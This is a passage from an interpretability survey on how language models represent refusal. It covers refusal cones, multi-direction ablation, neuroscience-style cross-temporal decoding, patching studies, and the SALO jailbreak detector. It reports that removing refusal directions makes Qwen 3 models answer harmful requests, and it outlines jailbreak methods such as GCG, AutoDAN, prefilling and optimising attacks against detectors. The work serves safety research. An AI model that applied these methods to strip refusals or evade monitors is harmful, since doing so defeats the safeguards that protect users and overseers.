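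A shared part plus a part specific to each vector explains both the moderate similarities and the common control. If these parts were all equal in length and at right angles to one another, any two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. These results support adding more dimensions, but not a rule for change over time.

### Cones and independent directions

Difference-in-means gives one vector for each set of prompts, so it cannot show how many other vectors would also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such vectors. They began with a random vector and adjusted it step by step towards three goals: adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones unchanged. Removing the resulting vectors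 lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40 per cent less, on average, than removing difference-in-means vectors.

They then looked for whole regions in which every vector controls refusal. They described such a region as a cone:

$$R_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Here $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight on $b_i$. With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The weights cannot be negative because $-b_1$ would push the model away from refusal. The subspace spanned by these vectors includes $-b_1$, so the cone is only part of it.

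Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tried, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 random vectors from each cone. The weakest vectors became much less effective as they added dimensions, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones.

A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. In the invented model that adds up its two entries, every vector in the upper right quarter raises the sum, yet there is only one decision rule. Nor does it help that the $b_i$ are perpendicular. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and $v$ has length 1, removing $v$ leaves the score along $r$ unchanged:

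$$r^{\top}(x - v v^{\top} x) = r^{\top} x$$

But this holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Suppose the next layer adds half of the first entry to the second. It would normally turn (2, 1) into (2, 2). If the experimenter has removed the first entry, the layer receives (0, 1), and the second entry stays at 1 instead of rising to 2. Removing one direction has therefore weakened the other, even though the two are perpendicular.

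Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, and removing either of them weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under consideration,

$$\cos(x^{l}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{l}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{l}, \mu) = \cos(x^{l}_{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

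where $x^{l}_{-\mu}$ is the hidden state when the experimenter removes $\mu$ throughout the network. In words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears, even after later layers have processed the result.

The search still found several refusal directions when this criterion was added as a penalty. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but all worked better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once stopped more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means vector. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This contrast is good evidence that refusal in this model has several components that can fail separately, all present at the last token of the prompt.

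It is less certain that the model normally uses all of the independent directions, because a search can find vectors that work under intervention but play no part in ordinary processing. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings of text that would weaken one of these directions when added to harmful requests. The strings they found got past the model's refusal 36 per cent of the time. Text alone can therefore affect the direction, but the search also rewarded strings for making the model comply, so the successes may not all be due to that direction.

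### Refusal subspaces in larger models

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found a quicker way to obtain several directions. It uses a recursive feature machine, a classifier that repeatedly works out which directions in its input matter and then gives those directions more weight. Winninger trained it to tell the hidden states of harmful prompts from those of harmless prompts on similar subjects, such as hacking a government database and securing one. After each round, the method computes

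$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output and $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the direction in which that output rises fastest at example $x_i$. For a linear probe this direction is the same everywhere, so $M$ contains only one direction. If the boundary between the two sets bends, the direction varies from example to example, and the main eigenvectors of $M$ span the subspace that the classifier depends on. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes this as a supervised form of principal component analysis.

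The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen 3 models answered with harmful information after Winninger edited their weights to remove these directions.

| Model | Unedited | Difference-in-means | Feature machine, 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
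| Qwen 3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Removing one direction was enough to stop most refusals in the smallest model, but not in the 8B and 14B models. General damage from the edits probably does not explain the 8B result, because removing up to ten random directions did not change that model's refusals at all, and its score on a broad knowledge test held up after the edits.

The Qwen 3 models reason in writing before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The extra directions all come from the last token of the prompt, before this reasoning starts, and removing five of them stops the 8B model from refusing most harmful requests. We can therefore mostly explain why a single direction fails for this model without assuming that refusal changes during the reasoning. The 14B model still refuses about four in five harmful requests. It may need more directions or better ones, or part of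 its refusal may arise later, during the reasoning.

Directions in a refusal cone can cause refusal as well as prevent it, but the extra directions do not reliably cause it. When Winninger added each direction in the 8B model, the main one caused refusals. The second did so on some prompts but soon made the text incoherent, the third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth had none. This may be because the classifier learned to recognise harmful prompts rather than refusals. Removing the extra directions might then stop the model from recognising harm, even though adding them is not enough to make it refuse. Winninger leaves open whether the asymmetry comes from the model or from a mistake in the implementation.

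The number of directions may also depend on how developers trained a model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examines this in OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Training on the opening words of refusals changed the model's hidden states, and the average change lined up with the refusal direction. When most refusals in the training data opened with the same few words, the changes lay mainly along a few directions, and removing one vector had a large effect. More varied openings spread the changes over more directions, and removing one vector tended to have less effect. The number of directions in one model is therefore a poor guide to the number in another.

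### Clusters in a picture

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is both multidimensional and nonlinear. They recorded hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts in six small models and reduced them to a few dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis is linear and keeps the directions along which the data vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points together and can bend the space to do so. They scored the separation between harmful and harmless prompts on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. Each model's best score was between −0.40 and −0.51 with principal component analysis, and between −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP.

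This gap is weak evidence that refusal is nonlinear. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels that mark prompts as harmful or harmless, so it may discard a direction that separates the two sets if the data vary little along it. A linear probe would find that direction easily. UMAP also tends to gather neighbours into compact groups, which raises the score. A fairer test would compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one on new prompts.

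Hildebrandt and colleagues also compared harmful with harmless prompts, rather than refused with answered ones, and did not intervene on the hidden states. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) shows that being able to separate groups of prompts may mean little. A simple classifier could tell three forms of the same prompts apart at every layer, including the first, with at most one error in 324. But a single direction only became a good predictor of which prompts the model would refuse from layer 31 onwards. At layers 50 to 55, it was nearly perfect, with a refused prompt scoring higher along that direction than an answered one in more than 99 per cent of possible pairs.

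Some of the maps by Hildebrandt and colleagues show harmful prompts splitting into smaller clusters. If these clusters are real, they could correspond to different types of harmful request. That would be a reason to use more than one direction, but it would not show that a curve or a dynamical model is needed.

### States that lie on a curve

Simpler concepts provide better evidence for curvature. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve closed into a loop for weekdays and months but stayed open for letters and ages.

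They then moved the hidden state from one answer to another by two routes:

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the start and end states, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their positions along the curve, and $s$ maps a position on the curve to a hidden state. Ordinary steering takes the straight route. On a circle, the straight line between opposite points passes through the centre, which is equally far from every day of the week.

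The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Over the four tasks, it was on average 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curve.

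They also worked backwards from a natural sequence of outputs, searching for hidden states that would produce it. In all four tasks, the path through the states they found matched the curve better than the straight route did, although the match was only moderate for ages. The curve therefore affects what the model does.

Wurgaft and colleagues call these sequences of outputs trajectories, but $t$ measures how far the experimenter has moved the state, not time in the model. Each point comes from a separate run in which the experimenter replaces the state at the chosen layer, so the experiment supports using a curve but does not test a dynamical model.

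In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how a model represents quantities it has to estimate. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 across lists, the model's hidden states traced a curve.

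Linear probes could identify the mean with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe that distinguished two neighbouring means did worse on pairs further along the curve. Probes can therefore be accurate on the whole set even though no single direction works everywhere. Steering also showed the limits of a single direction. When Sarfati and colleagues moved states in a straight line from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, the predictions became much more spread out. Moving states along the curve changed the mean but kept the spread close to its original value.

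None of these studies shows that refusal lies on a curve, and Wurgaft and colleagues list it among the concepts still to test. Weekdays have a known order and the model answers with a weekday, so it is easy to check whether a state halfway between two weekdays produces a day between them. Refusal has no such order, but an experimenter could create one by ranking prompts by how often the model refuses them, then check whether a probe trained on clear cases also works on borderline ones. If it does, there is little reason to fit a curve.

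One experiment by Sarfati and colleagues does require describing how the model's state changes over time. They gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched the mean to 700 and tracked the model's predictions from number to number. The predicted mean moved quickly to its new value, while the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. A map of the curve shows where the states lie but not how fast the model moves between them, so explaining those two speeds requires a rule for updating the state.

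They compared the model with one such rule, an ideal observer that assumes the distribution never changes and so averages all the numbers it has received. Three hundred numbers after the switch, the observer's estimate of the mean would still be about 392. The model had moved to the new mean much sooner, so this rule does not describe how the model updates.

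## Testing whether a direction holds across layers and prompt tokens

A direction that works at one layer and one token may fail at others. A model might represent refusal along one vector in layer 10 and a different one in layer 15, or its representation might change between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings that last several seconds. Their standard test is cross-temporal decoding, in which they train a probe at each time and test it at every other time.

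### How cross-temporal decoding works

In an invented model, each hidden state is a pair of numbers that encodes yes or no. At step 0, the state is (1, 0) for yes and (−1, 0) for no. Both states rotate by 30 degrees at every step, so the state for yes moves to (0.87, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.87), then (0, 1). The best probe at step 0 uses the first number as its score. Its score for yes is 1, then 0.87, then 0.5, and finally 0, when both answers score the same. The information is still there, because a new probe fitted at each step would score 1 every time.

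The full test applies every probe to every step:

| Probe from | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |

The diagonal shows whether the information is present at each step, and the other entries show whether the same direction still carries it. With a fixed direction and a constant signal, every entry would be 1. Here the scores drop with distance from the diagonal, which is typical of a changing code. If the rotation continued, the probe from step 0 would score −0.5 at step 4 and −1 at step 6, where it would get every answer wrong.

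Accuracy can greatly understate this rotation. Suppose each entry also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probe from step 0 would then be 98 per cent accurate at step 0, 96 per cent at step 1, 84 per cent at step 2 and 50 per cent at step 3, so the first 30 degrees of rotation would lower its accuracy by only two percentage points.

All the states lie in one fixed plane, and the distance between yes and no is always 2, so keeping both coordinates loses nothing. But the plane alone doesn't provide a fixed readout, because the point (−1, 0) means "no" at step 0 and "yes" at step 6. Interpreting a point also requires knowing the step.

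Conversely, a fixed probe can work at every step even when the state moves a long way. In another invented model, the state at step $t$ is $(1, t)$ for yes and $(-1, t)$ for no, so a probe that takes the first entry is always right. Neuroscientists have found both patterns in the same part of the brain.

### Stable and changing codes in prefrontal cortex

The evidence comes mostly from studies of working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds. In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) analysed recordings from monkeys that saw a spot flash at one of several locations, waited, and then moved their eyes to the remembered location. In the main experiment, the wait lasted three seconds and the recordings covered 698 neurons.

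They split the trials into two independent halves. In each half, they calculated how every neuron's average firing differed between each pair of locations. They then correlated the pattern of differences at time $t_1$ in one half with the pattern at time $t_2$ in the other, giving a matrix $r(t_1, t_2)$. If they had used the same trials for both, shared noise would have raised the diagonal and made any code look as if it were changing.

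A low value away from the diagonal is not enough to show a change of direction, because the signal may simply be weak at one of the two times. Spaak and colleagues therefore required both

$$r(t_1,t_1) > r(t_1,t_2) \quad\text{and}\quad r(t_2,t_2) > r(t_1,t_2)$$

to hold by a statistically significant margin. If a signal keeps its direction and only fades, the value for the pair of times falls between the two diagonal values, so one of the conditions fails.

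By this standard, the code changed while the spot was visible and shortly afterwards. The code was stable from about one second after the spot appeared, and a pattern taken from one part of the wait could be used to read the location in the rest. The code changed early on partly because about a quarter of the location-selective neurons (83 of 324) switched their preferred location at some point in the trial, and partly because different neurons were active at different times. In simulations where no neuron could switch, the code still changed considerably, so the timing of the neurons' activity accounts for much of the effect.

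The relations between locations hardly changed. In a second experiment with eight locations, Spaak and colleagues measured the distance between the activity patterns for every pair. The distances soon after the spot appeared correlated at 0.91 with those during the wait. The rotating example also preserves these relations, since a rotation changes every direction but no distance.

Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, added an interruption to the wait, a second picture that showed the monkey how large its reward would be. In one region, they separated neurons whose resting activity changed slowly from those whose resting activity changed quickly. The code in the fast neurons never became stable. In the slow neurons, it reversed between the appearance of the spot and the first part of the wait,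 as in the rotating example after more than 90 degrees. It then stayed stable until the reward picture disrupted it, after which a probe trained on the first part of the wait no longer worked reliably.

Correlating raw activity can hide such a reversal. When Cavanagh and colleagues did this, they found a positive correlation between every pair of times, which they attribute to neurons that fire a lot throughout the trial. After they subtracted each neuron's average over all locations, the correlation between the two periods was negative. Comparing whole hidden states in a language model can hide a change in the same way, since a large component common to all prompts can make the states look alike while the direction that separates the prompts changes.

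Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, found a stable readout despite large changes in activity, using recordings from an eye-movement task and a task comparing two vibrations. The population's state at the end of the wait was no more similar to its state early in the wait than to its state before the trial's first stimulus. They averaged the activity for each stimulus over the whole wait and ran principal component analysis on the averages, which gave a two-dimensional subspace for location and a single direction for vibration frequency. Within these, the activity for each stimulus stayed in roughly the same place, although the method did not favour stability over time.

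Murray and colleagues also refitted the subspace every quarter of a second. The refitted subspaces captured more of the difference between stimuli than the fixed one while the stimulus was present, but about as much during the wait. A refitted subspace did worse than the fixed one when tested more than half a second from the time of its fit. A direction fitted to many times can therefore generalise better across time than one fitted to a single time. An experimenter whose single-token direction fails at other tokens should try fitting one direction to all the tokens together before giving up on fixed directions.

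A representation can change somewhat even when a decoder works at every time point. *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* reports a subspace from which the memory could be read both before and after a distraction. However, the clusters for different memories had shifted within that subspace, and a task that required finer distinctions might have exposed the shift. A binary label such as "refuses" or "answers" is especially likely to hide such a shift because it is so coarse.

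It may seem odd for a brain to store a memory along one direction after receiving it along another. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, offer an explanation based on artificial networks that they trained to remember a stimulus. Consider two numbers that follow the rule

$$x_1 \leftarrow x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad x_2 \leftarrow 0$$

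An input of (1, 0) stays at (1, 0). An equally strong input of (0, 1) becomes (3, 0) after one step and stays there. The input of this strength that leaves the strongest memory is about (0.32, 0.95), which lies mostly along the second entry even though the memory lies along the first. Stroud and colleagues found that in networks with unrestricted connections, the best inputs were nearly perpendicular to the states that later held the memory. Forcing the inputs into the memory's own subspace made performance worse. They also found signs of the same strategy in recordings from monkeys.

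A layer of a language model can take information from one direction and write the result along another, so two refusal vectors from different layers may be nearly perpendicular and still be part of the same process.

### Applying the test to a prompt

Every probe has both a layer and a token position, and an experimenter can vary one while holding the other fixed. Comparing tokens requires matching positions across prompts. The twelfth token of one request has no particular relation to the twelfth token of another, but the template tokens after the request are the same in every prompt. An experimenter can also count positions from an event, such as the first harmful word.

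The results also mean something different from those in neuroscience, because a language model can still access the hidden states of earlier tokens through attention, whereas a brain's past activity persists only through the traces it has left. If a direction stops working at the last token of the prompt, the model may still be using it at an earlier one.

Calculating the angle between two directions is quicker than testing each on the other's data, but directions that are far apart can still work well on each other's data. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, extracted two directions for harmful requests in four small chat models, one from the last token of the template and the other from the maximum of each hidden-state entry over all the request's tokens. In the same layer, the two were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine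 similarity of 0.29). Yet when each was tested on the other's data, the harmful prompt scored higher than the harmless one in 91 to 99 per cent of possible pairs.

The two sets of data may still depend on different directions. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the whole-request data and fitted a new one, the new direction detected harm almost as well as before. So a good result away from the diagonal shows that a direction remains usable at another position, but a different direction may work better there.

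The choice of score also matters, because a direction can rank pairs well yet miss most harmful prompts at a strict threshold. In Gemma 3, the direction for harm turned by 73 degrees between the base model and the chat model that Google trained from it. In the chat model, the base model's direction still ranked 92 per cent of pairs correctly, against 98 per cent for the chat model's own direction. But with the threshold set to flag only 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the base model's direction caught 18 per cent of harmful prompts, while the chat model's own caught 75 per cent. For a direction meant to be used as an alarm, detection rates at a realistic threshold are therefore a better score to put in the matrix.

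Reading a property at a position is also different from controlling it there. An experimenter can test control by adding the vector from one position at another and recording how often the model refuses. These refusal rates form a second matrix, which may differ from the first.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Low scores away from the diagonal may mean that one signal has changed direction, or that the model represents different properties at the two positions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that harmfulness and refusal are two such properties.

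Chat models refuse harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request are missing. Both the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt can draw on every word of the request. If the template tokens affect refusal, the model must do further processing between those two positions.

Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At each token position, they checked whether the hidden states of these exceptions were closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or the cluster of answered harmless requests. At the last token of the request, hidden states tended to group by harmfulness, so the harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful ones it refused. At the last token of the prompt, hidden states tended to group by refusal, so those same requests were closer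 to the harmless ones it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the corresponding pattern.

A standard cross-temporal test would not have distinguished two separate signals from one signal that rotates. Suppose one direction carries harmfulness at the end of the request and another carries refusal at the end of the prompt. Harmfulness and refusal agree on ordinary prompts, so a probe trained at the first position would fail at the second, just as it would if a single signal had rotated by 90 degrees. Only prompts on which the two properties disagree can separate these explanations.

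Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the request. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers asked whether a given request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction did not change it.

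The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, because the refusal direction might have had no effect or might have made "No" more likely. Zhao and colleagues' example of a request about making a bomb is more informative, because the normal answer is "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". If that direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work fairly shallowly, by producing words that express refusal.

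Their work on jailbreaks also separates harmfulness from refusal. Jailbreak prompts generally moved hidden states away from the refusal cluster, but some states stayed close to the harmful cluster. For prompts that use persuasion to get past Qwen 2's refusal, a detector based on the harmfulness clusters was 75 per cent accurate, against 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions so that jailbreaks have more difficulty separating them.

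Measuring harmfulness at the end of the request is risky, however, because the final token differs between prompts. Llorente-Saguer found that every prompt in a popular harmful set ended in a full stop, while almost none in a popular harmless set did, so final punctuation alone could separate the sets almost perfectly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the request explained the scores along a harm direction extracted at this position. Punctuation is unlikely to explain why steering changed the model's judgement of the cake request, but it could affect the clusters. A repeat of the analysis should use harmful and harmless requests that end in the same tokens.

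### Patching hidden states across the prompt

Probes show where information is present. To find out where it can change the reply, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, copied hidden states from one run of the model into another, a method called causal tracing or patching. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the harmful part, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They ran the harmful prompt and saved its hidden states, then ran the harmless prompt and replaced the hidden states at one token in three neighbouring layers with the saved ones. If the model then refused to explain how to make a cake, the copied states were enough to cause refusal in that prompt.

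They repeated this for every token and layer, first with one pair of prompts in Qwen 2.5 3B and then with 40 pairs aligned at the harmful word. As expected, copying states from before the harmful word had no effect, because the prompts in each pair are identical up to that point. At the harmful word itself, copying caused refusals even in early layers. At the next token, copying had no effect in early layers but a very strong one in middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token of the prompt.

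Another experiment with 160 pairs compared the token just after the harmful word with the last token. In Llama 3.2 3B, copying three layers at the earlier token caused refusal in more than 60 per cent of pairs at best, against about 30 per cent at the last token. When Hu and colleagues copied six tokens at once, the window ending at the last token caused refusal slightly more often than the other window. They point out that the prompts were short, so a six-token window at the end often also included the token after the harmful word.

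The effect is large at the harmful word because, in the earliest layers, the hidden state at "cake" mostly represents the word "cake". Replacing it with the state from "bomb" is nearly the same as changing the prompt to one about bombs, which the model refuses. Later layers add more context, but the state still contains information about the word.

This may also apply to the peak at the next token. By the middle layers, attention could have copied information about "bomb" to that position, so patching could be transferring the topic, a judgement that the request is harmful, or a decision to refuse. Hu and colleagues interpret the peak as the place where the model constructs its refusal. But in the bomb prompt the next token is the question mark that ends the request. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at that position group by whether the request is harmful rather than by whether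 the model refuses, and that adding the harmfulness direction there makes a model refuse. The two sets of results are compatible if the peak reflects recognition of harm and the decision to refuse comes later. Copying states from a prompt that contains "bomb" but that the model answers, such as a question about the history of the bomb, would test whether the word alone is enough to cause refusal.

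Anything that affects the first word of the reply must reach the last token, despite the weaker effect there, because the model calculates that word from this token's final hidden state. But copying states into the last token leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and still about cake, and higher layers and later words of the reply can attend to it. Hu and colleagues saw a sign of this when some patches produced the "I'm" of "I'm sorry", but the model continued with "happy".

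### A detector that looks at the whole prompt

Hu and colleagues used these results to build a jailbreak detector called SALO. It arranges every token's hidden states from about 11 middle layers in a grid of layers and tokens. It then moves small learned filters over the grid, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens, and combines each filter's strongest response into one score. They trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from which they had removed known jailbreaks, and set its threshold to flag 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

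They tested it on plain harmful requests and three attacks. Prefilling makes the reply begin with words of agreement, GCG adds an optimised string to the end of the request, and AutoDAN searches for natural-sounding text that keeps the model from refusing. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector caught in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | Plain requests | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
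|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction at the last token | 13 | 17 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Linear probe | 93 | 87 | 64 | 99 |
| SALO | 98 | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| SALO with single-point filters | 99 | 99 | 80 | 98 |
| SALO with averages instead of maxima | 93 | 96 | 75 | 0 |

SALO also caught at least 88 per cent of the prompts from every attack in Qwen 2.5 7B and at least 96 per cent in Mistral 7B. Its lead over the linear probe was largest in Mistral, where the probe caught only 32 per cent of AutoDAN prompts and SALO caught 99 per cent. For GCG in Mistral, Hu and colleagues report a margin of up to 75 per cent, but their figures, 96.5 and 71.0, differ by 25.5 points.

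A detector that examines every token has an advantage against GCG and prefilling. Both attacks add text after the harmful request, and causal attention prevents later text from changing the hidden states of earlier tokens. The traces of the request are therefore the same as they would be without the attack, even if the last token looks harmless. This is a good reason to monitor the whole prompt, whether the refusal direction is fixed or changing.

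The comparison with one direction at the last token is weaker evidence than it seems. That detector caught only 13 per cent of plain harmful requests, so it was failing even without an attack. It still ranked 90 per cent of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest correctly, which suggests that the threshold from XSTest did not suit the other prompts. The comparison lacks a detector that takes the maximum score along one direction across all tokens.

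The version of SALO with single-point filters comes close to testing fixed directions across layers and tokens. Each filter covers one layer and one token at a time and uses the same weights across the grid, so the detector measures scores along a fixed set of directions and keeps the highest score for each. Shuffling the tokens' hidden states would not change its output. It still matched the full detector on plain requests and prefilling and was only slightly worse on AutoDAN, while the wider filters added about five points on GCG. SALO's success therefore seems to come mostly from checking many layers and tokens, and little from the order of the states. But the set may include different directions for different layers, so the result does not show that one direction is enough.

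Averaging over token positions gives poor results, which supports the claim that the signal is confined to a few positions. AutoDAN prompts surround the request with a lot of text, and averaging over all of it may dilute the signal.

SALO missed about 15 per cent of GCG attacks on Llama. It also depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful, so Hu and colleagues warn that it may miss requests encoded in a format such as Base64 if the model fails to decode them. In a test with 70 prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, they optimised the GCG string against the detector as well as the model, and detection fell from 98.6 to 84.3 per cent. The attack also produced fewer harmful answers, for 7 per cent of prompts instead of 25.7 per cent, often because the string had destroyed the meaning of the request. The attack ran for only 50 optimisation steps, and a longer one might do better.

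### Whether refusal follows a trajectory

Hu and colleagues call the pattern in their patching results a "refusal trajectory". Each point on their map comes from a separate intervention and shows how often inserting the harmful prompt's hidden state at that layer and token causes refusal. The map therefore shows where these states can change the outcome, but not how one state leads to the next.

They also describe a diagonal pattern, in which the effect moves to deeper layers at later tokens, and interpret it as a handover from one stage to the next. Part of this pattern follows from the network's design, because information from one token can reach a later token only in a higher layer. A signal that starts at the harmful word therefore cannot be present at later tokens in the earliest layers. Any information about that word, including information unrelated to refusal, would show some of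 the same pattern.

A cross-temporal test could show whether the signal's direction changes between prompt tokens. It would train a probe at the token after the harmful word and test it at the last token of the prompt, using harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. If the probe still predicted refusal, a fixed direction with a varying score would explain the map. If it failed but a new probe trained at the last token succeeded, the description would need more directions. Evidence for a dynamical model would also require a fitted rule that holds on new prompts, and Hu and colleagues did not fit one.

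## Following refusal through a model's written reasoning

A chat model that answers immediately must refuse or comply within the first few words of its reply. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, often hundreds of tokens or more. Its decision whether to refuse could form before that text, during it, or in the step from the text to the reply. The model usually picks tokens partly at random, and each token becomes input for all later ones, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different outcomes.

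### How an early change spreads or disappears

If an experimenter changes a hidden state early in the reasoning, the change can affect later tokens through attention, which reads cached information about earlier tokens, or by leading the model to write a different word.

*VERS* (2026), which introduces a method for steering reasoning models at paragraph breaks, measured the effect of the cache separately. It took 789 answers written under steering and ran the identical text of each through the model twice, once with steering and once without. About 1 per cent of tokens came straight after a steered break, and steering typically changed their probabilities several hundredfold. It barely changed the probabilities of the other tokens, which it could affect only through the cache. In this case, any large and lasting effect had to come through the words. Steering at every token might leave more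 in the cache.

Written reasoning can amplify the effect of steering. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered a model's decision whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine, using a vector taken from hidden states just before the reasoning begins. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest steering towards calling a tool changed 62 of 100 decisions when the model reasoned first, but 29 when it did not. The steering stayed on throughout, so longer outputs also gave it more tokens to act on. The reasoning often supplied arguments for the new decision. For example, when a user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control, the steered model argued for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

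A model can also counteract steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models away from their assigned task. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the steering was still active. It did so at a rate of 3.8 per cent, and smaller models did so less often. The on-topic words the model had just written did not fully explain why it stayed on topic, so some of the resistance seems to come from its hidden states.

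### Resampling the reasoning

To find where an outcome becomes fixed, researchers can stop a model partway, let it continue many times from there, and count how often each outcome occurs. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this token by token, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) did it for whole sentences of reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) adapted the sentence method to refusal.

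The researchers studied four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation, which means imitating a larger model's output. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety policies. The main dataset held 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and the researchers added 500 more borderline prompts for their first experiment. For each prompt they generated five reasoning traces, then five replies to each trace. Another model scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer.

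If the reasoning influences the outcome, replies that share a trace should vary less than replies that share only a prompt. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores in each case.

| Model | Mean score | Spread with the same prompt | Spread with the same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
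| Qwen 3 8B | 0.48 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread fell in every model, but part of the fall would occur even if the reasoning had no effect, because five replies tend to show less spread than 25. If each reply had a 10 per cent chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scored 0, whatever the reasoning, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.28 for 25 replies and 0.17 for five. This fall of 38 per cent is the same as the fall for Qwen 3 8B.

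The fall of 93 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B is far too large to arise this way. Results from single prompts are also strong evidence. For one prompt, the DeepSeek Llama model wrote five traces, and Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten replies from each. Every reply scored 0 for three of the traces and 1 for the other two.

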